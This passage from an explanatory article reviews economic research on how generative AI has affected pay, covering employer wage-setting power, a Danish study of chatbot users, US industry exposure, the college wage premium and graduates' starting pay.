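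Azar and colleagues suggest that pay fell because exposed workers have fewer other jobs to go to. The yearly rate of moving straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points more for the most exposed workers than for the least exposed, a difference equal to 29 percent of the earlier average rate. Exposed workers were no more likely to leave their jobs for a long spell without work.

An employer can pay people less than they are worth to the firm if they are unlikely to leave over it. In a standard model of this power,

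Gap between a worker's value to the firm and pay, as a share of pay = 1 ÷ (2 × e)

where e is the percentage fall in the rate of leaving when pay rises by 1 percent. For the most exposed fifth of workers, Azar and colleagues estimate that e fell from about 5.2 to 2.9, which widens the gap from about 10 to 17 percent. If workers' value to the firm did not change, their pay would fall by about 6 percent. Azar and colleagues present the gaps as an illustration, since the formula ignores bargaining and internal pay rules.

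Fear of AI could further weaken workers' bargaining position, because people who worry about losing their jobs may be slower to ask for a raise. In a survey by Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, 2026), the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

Individual workers can still benefit from knowing how to use AI. Recruits who listed generative AI skills on their online profiles had starting pay 8 to 9 percent higher than other recruits in the same firm, occupation and area. But starting pay was lower where more of the workforce had such skills, so the advantage may shrink as the skills spread.

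### Chatbot users in Denmark

Exposure scores can't show whether someone uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to government records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

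Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who did not use chatbots, and other users earned about 4 percent more. These gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed. Without the earlier records, researchers using a survey could have mistaken the gaps for higher pay for AI skills.

After the release, users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. About 98 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

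Early-career jobs became scarcer in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but they did not decline faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their share of all jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points from 8 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that employers' encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the fall.

Some chatbot users earned more by changing occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but they were too few to change the average. The 12 points include the usual gains from moving to a better-paid job, so not all of the difference can be due to AI.

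Makridis and Johnston object in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Danish institutions keep wages from adjusting. Collective agreements cover about 82 percent of Danish workers, compared with about 12 percent of American workers. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that most workers in the occupations they studied negotiate pay with their employer every year, and that Danish firms can hire and dismiss almost as easily as American ones. They found no effect even among software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is set individually. The estimates for single occupations are imprecise, but institutions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

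A more serious limit is that the study covers chatbots and ends in 2024, so it can't rule out effects from later systems that complete long tasks on their own.

Comparing users with non-users also misses changes that affect both. If AI lowered the price of marketing copy, every marketer could earn less, and the gap between users and non-users might stay at zero. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent share of all Danish earnings. Almost no non-users reported an effect on their pay. There is therefore good evidence that the effect on pay in Denmark was very small up to 2024.

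### Industries that gained

Makridis and Johnston compare the same industry in different American states, using records that cover more than 95 percent of employers from 2017 to 2024. An industry may employ more programmers or bid writers in one state than in another, which makes it more exposed to AI there. For each standard deviation of exposure, output was about 10 percent higher by 2024, employment 3.9 percent higher and the total wage bill 4.8 percent higher. Pay per worker was therefore only about 0.9 percent higher.

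The results depended on the kind of exposure to AI. Where AI needs a person to work with it, employment rose by about 4 percent and wages also grew. Where AI can do the work alone, employment did not change significantly and the total wage bill fell slightly, which suggests lower pay per worker.

Makridis and Johnston also examined hourly pay in a government survey of households. By 2023–24, each standard deviation of AI exposure had raised pay by 1.4 percent for graduates and 0.46 percent for other workers, as the simple version of skill bias predicts. Workers aged 22 to 30 gained 1.4 percent and older workers gained 0.95 percent. This conflicts with the junior pay cuts that Azar and colleagues found, but the survey records pay only for people with jobs, so it leaves out young people whom employers did not hire.

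AI is unlikely to have caused all these gains, because they began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston credit earlier AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, but office industries were also booming during the pandemic.

Whatever the cause, workers received a modest part of the extra output. If wages are 60 percent of output at the start, a 4.8 percent rise in the wage bill is worth 2.9 percent of output, or about 29 cents of each extra dollar. The wage share falls from 60 to about 57 percent. (The ProMarket article gives a fall of five percentage points, which does not match its other figures.)

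### The college premium and graduates' starting pay

The college premium stalled around 2000 and has fallen since 2022. The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree Shrinks* (2026) reports that the premium is back at its mid-1990s level. The article attributes a third of the fall to AI, but the study it reports on estimates 28 percent, and that estimate is not causal.

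According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, by 2026 an occupation fully exposed to AI paid about 8 percent less than it would have without exposure. The researchers multiplied this effect by the difference in exposure between graduates and other workers to estimate the change in the college premium. For example, if graduates' jobs scored 0.2 higher on a scale from zero to one, the premium would fall by about 1.7 log points.

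Part of the fall in the college wage premium came from faster pay growth for high-school graduates. The San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (2023) found that this, rather than slower growth for college graduates, caused the drop after the pandemic, when employers were competing for scarce workers. A smaller premium can therefore be good news for workers without degrees, and it need not involve AI.

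The college pay premium is still large for young adults. Michigan Future's *recent college graduates are doing just fine* (2026) reports that working graduates aged 25 to 34 had median earnings of $70,770 in 2024, 76 percent more than the $40,270 earned by those with only a high-school diploma. The Economic Policy Institute's *Gender and racial wage gaps are wide among young college graduates* puts average hourly pay for graduates aged 22 to 27 at $26.87, with men at $29.65 and women at $25.47. These hourly figures are averages over the three years to March 2026, so they can't show whether starting pay has changed since ChatGPT's release.

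The Census Bureau study found 13 percent lower initial earnings among the most exposed new graduates. Part of that drop could have occurred without any employer cutting pay, because some of these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Suppose 60 of every 100 graduates start in exposed jobs at $60,000 and 40 start elsewhere at $40,000, for an average of $52,000. If exposed employers hire 12 fewer graduates and those 12 take the lower-paying jobs, the average falls almost 5 percent, to $49,600. A study of pay within each occupation would find no change in this example.

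### Why salaries have hardly moved

Wages may adjust slowly because firms rarely cut the salaries of existing staff. Weaker demand should therefore first lower the pay they offer recruits. The figures from Azar and colleagues fit this, since advertised pay fell more than the pay of all workers. The payroll records fit it less well, because young recruits' salaries had not fallen in relative terms after three and a half years.

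Opposing effects may also cancel out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied AI from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour fell in the tasks most exposed to it. Azar and colleagues cite the same work as finding only small effects on overall employment. Makridis and Johnston's contrast between AI that works with people and AI that works alone also fits. But if gains and losses cancelled out only on average, pay should have diverged between young and old workers or between more and less exposed jobs, and the payroll records show little such divergence.

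The simplest explanation is that AI has had little effect on pay so far, as in Denmark. A small change in pay can accompany a large change in employment because employers can substitute fairly easily between younger and older workers. Suppose AI reduced demand for young workers in exposed occupations by 19 percent, the full employment shortfall, and their pay fell until firms were willing to employ all of them. With Acemoglu and Autor's elasticity of substitution of 3.7 between workers of different experience, young workers' relative pay would need to fall by only about 5.5 percent. With the estimates of 9 to 13 from Bengali and colleagues, it would need to fall by about 2 percent. The actual fall would be smaller still, because much of the adjustment has been in employment. A change that small would be within the Danish study's margin of error and easy to miss in American salary data that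 leave out bonuses.
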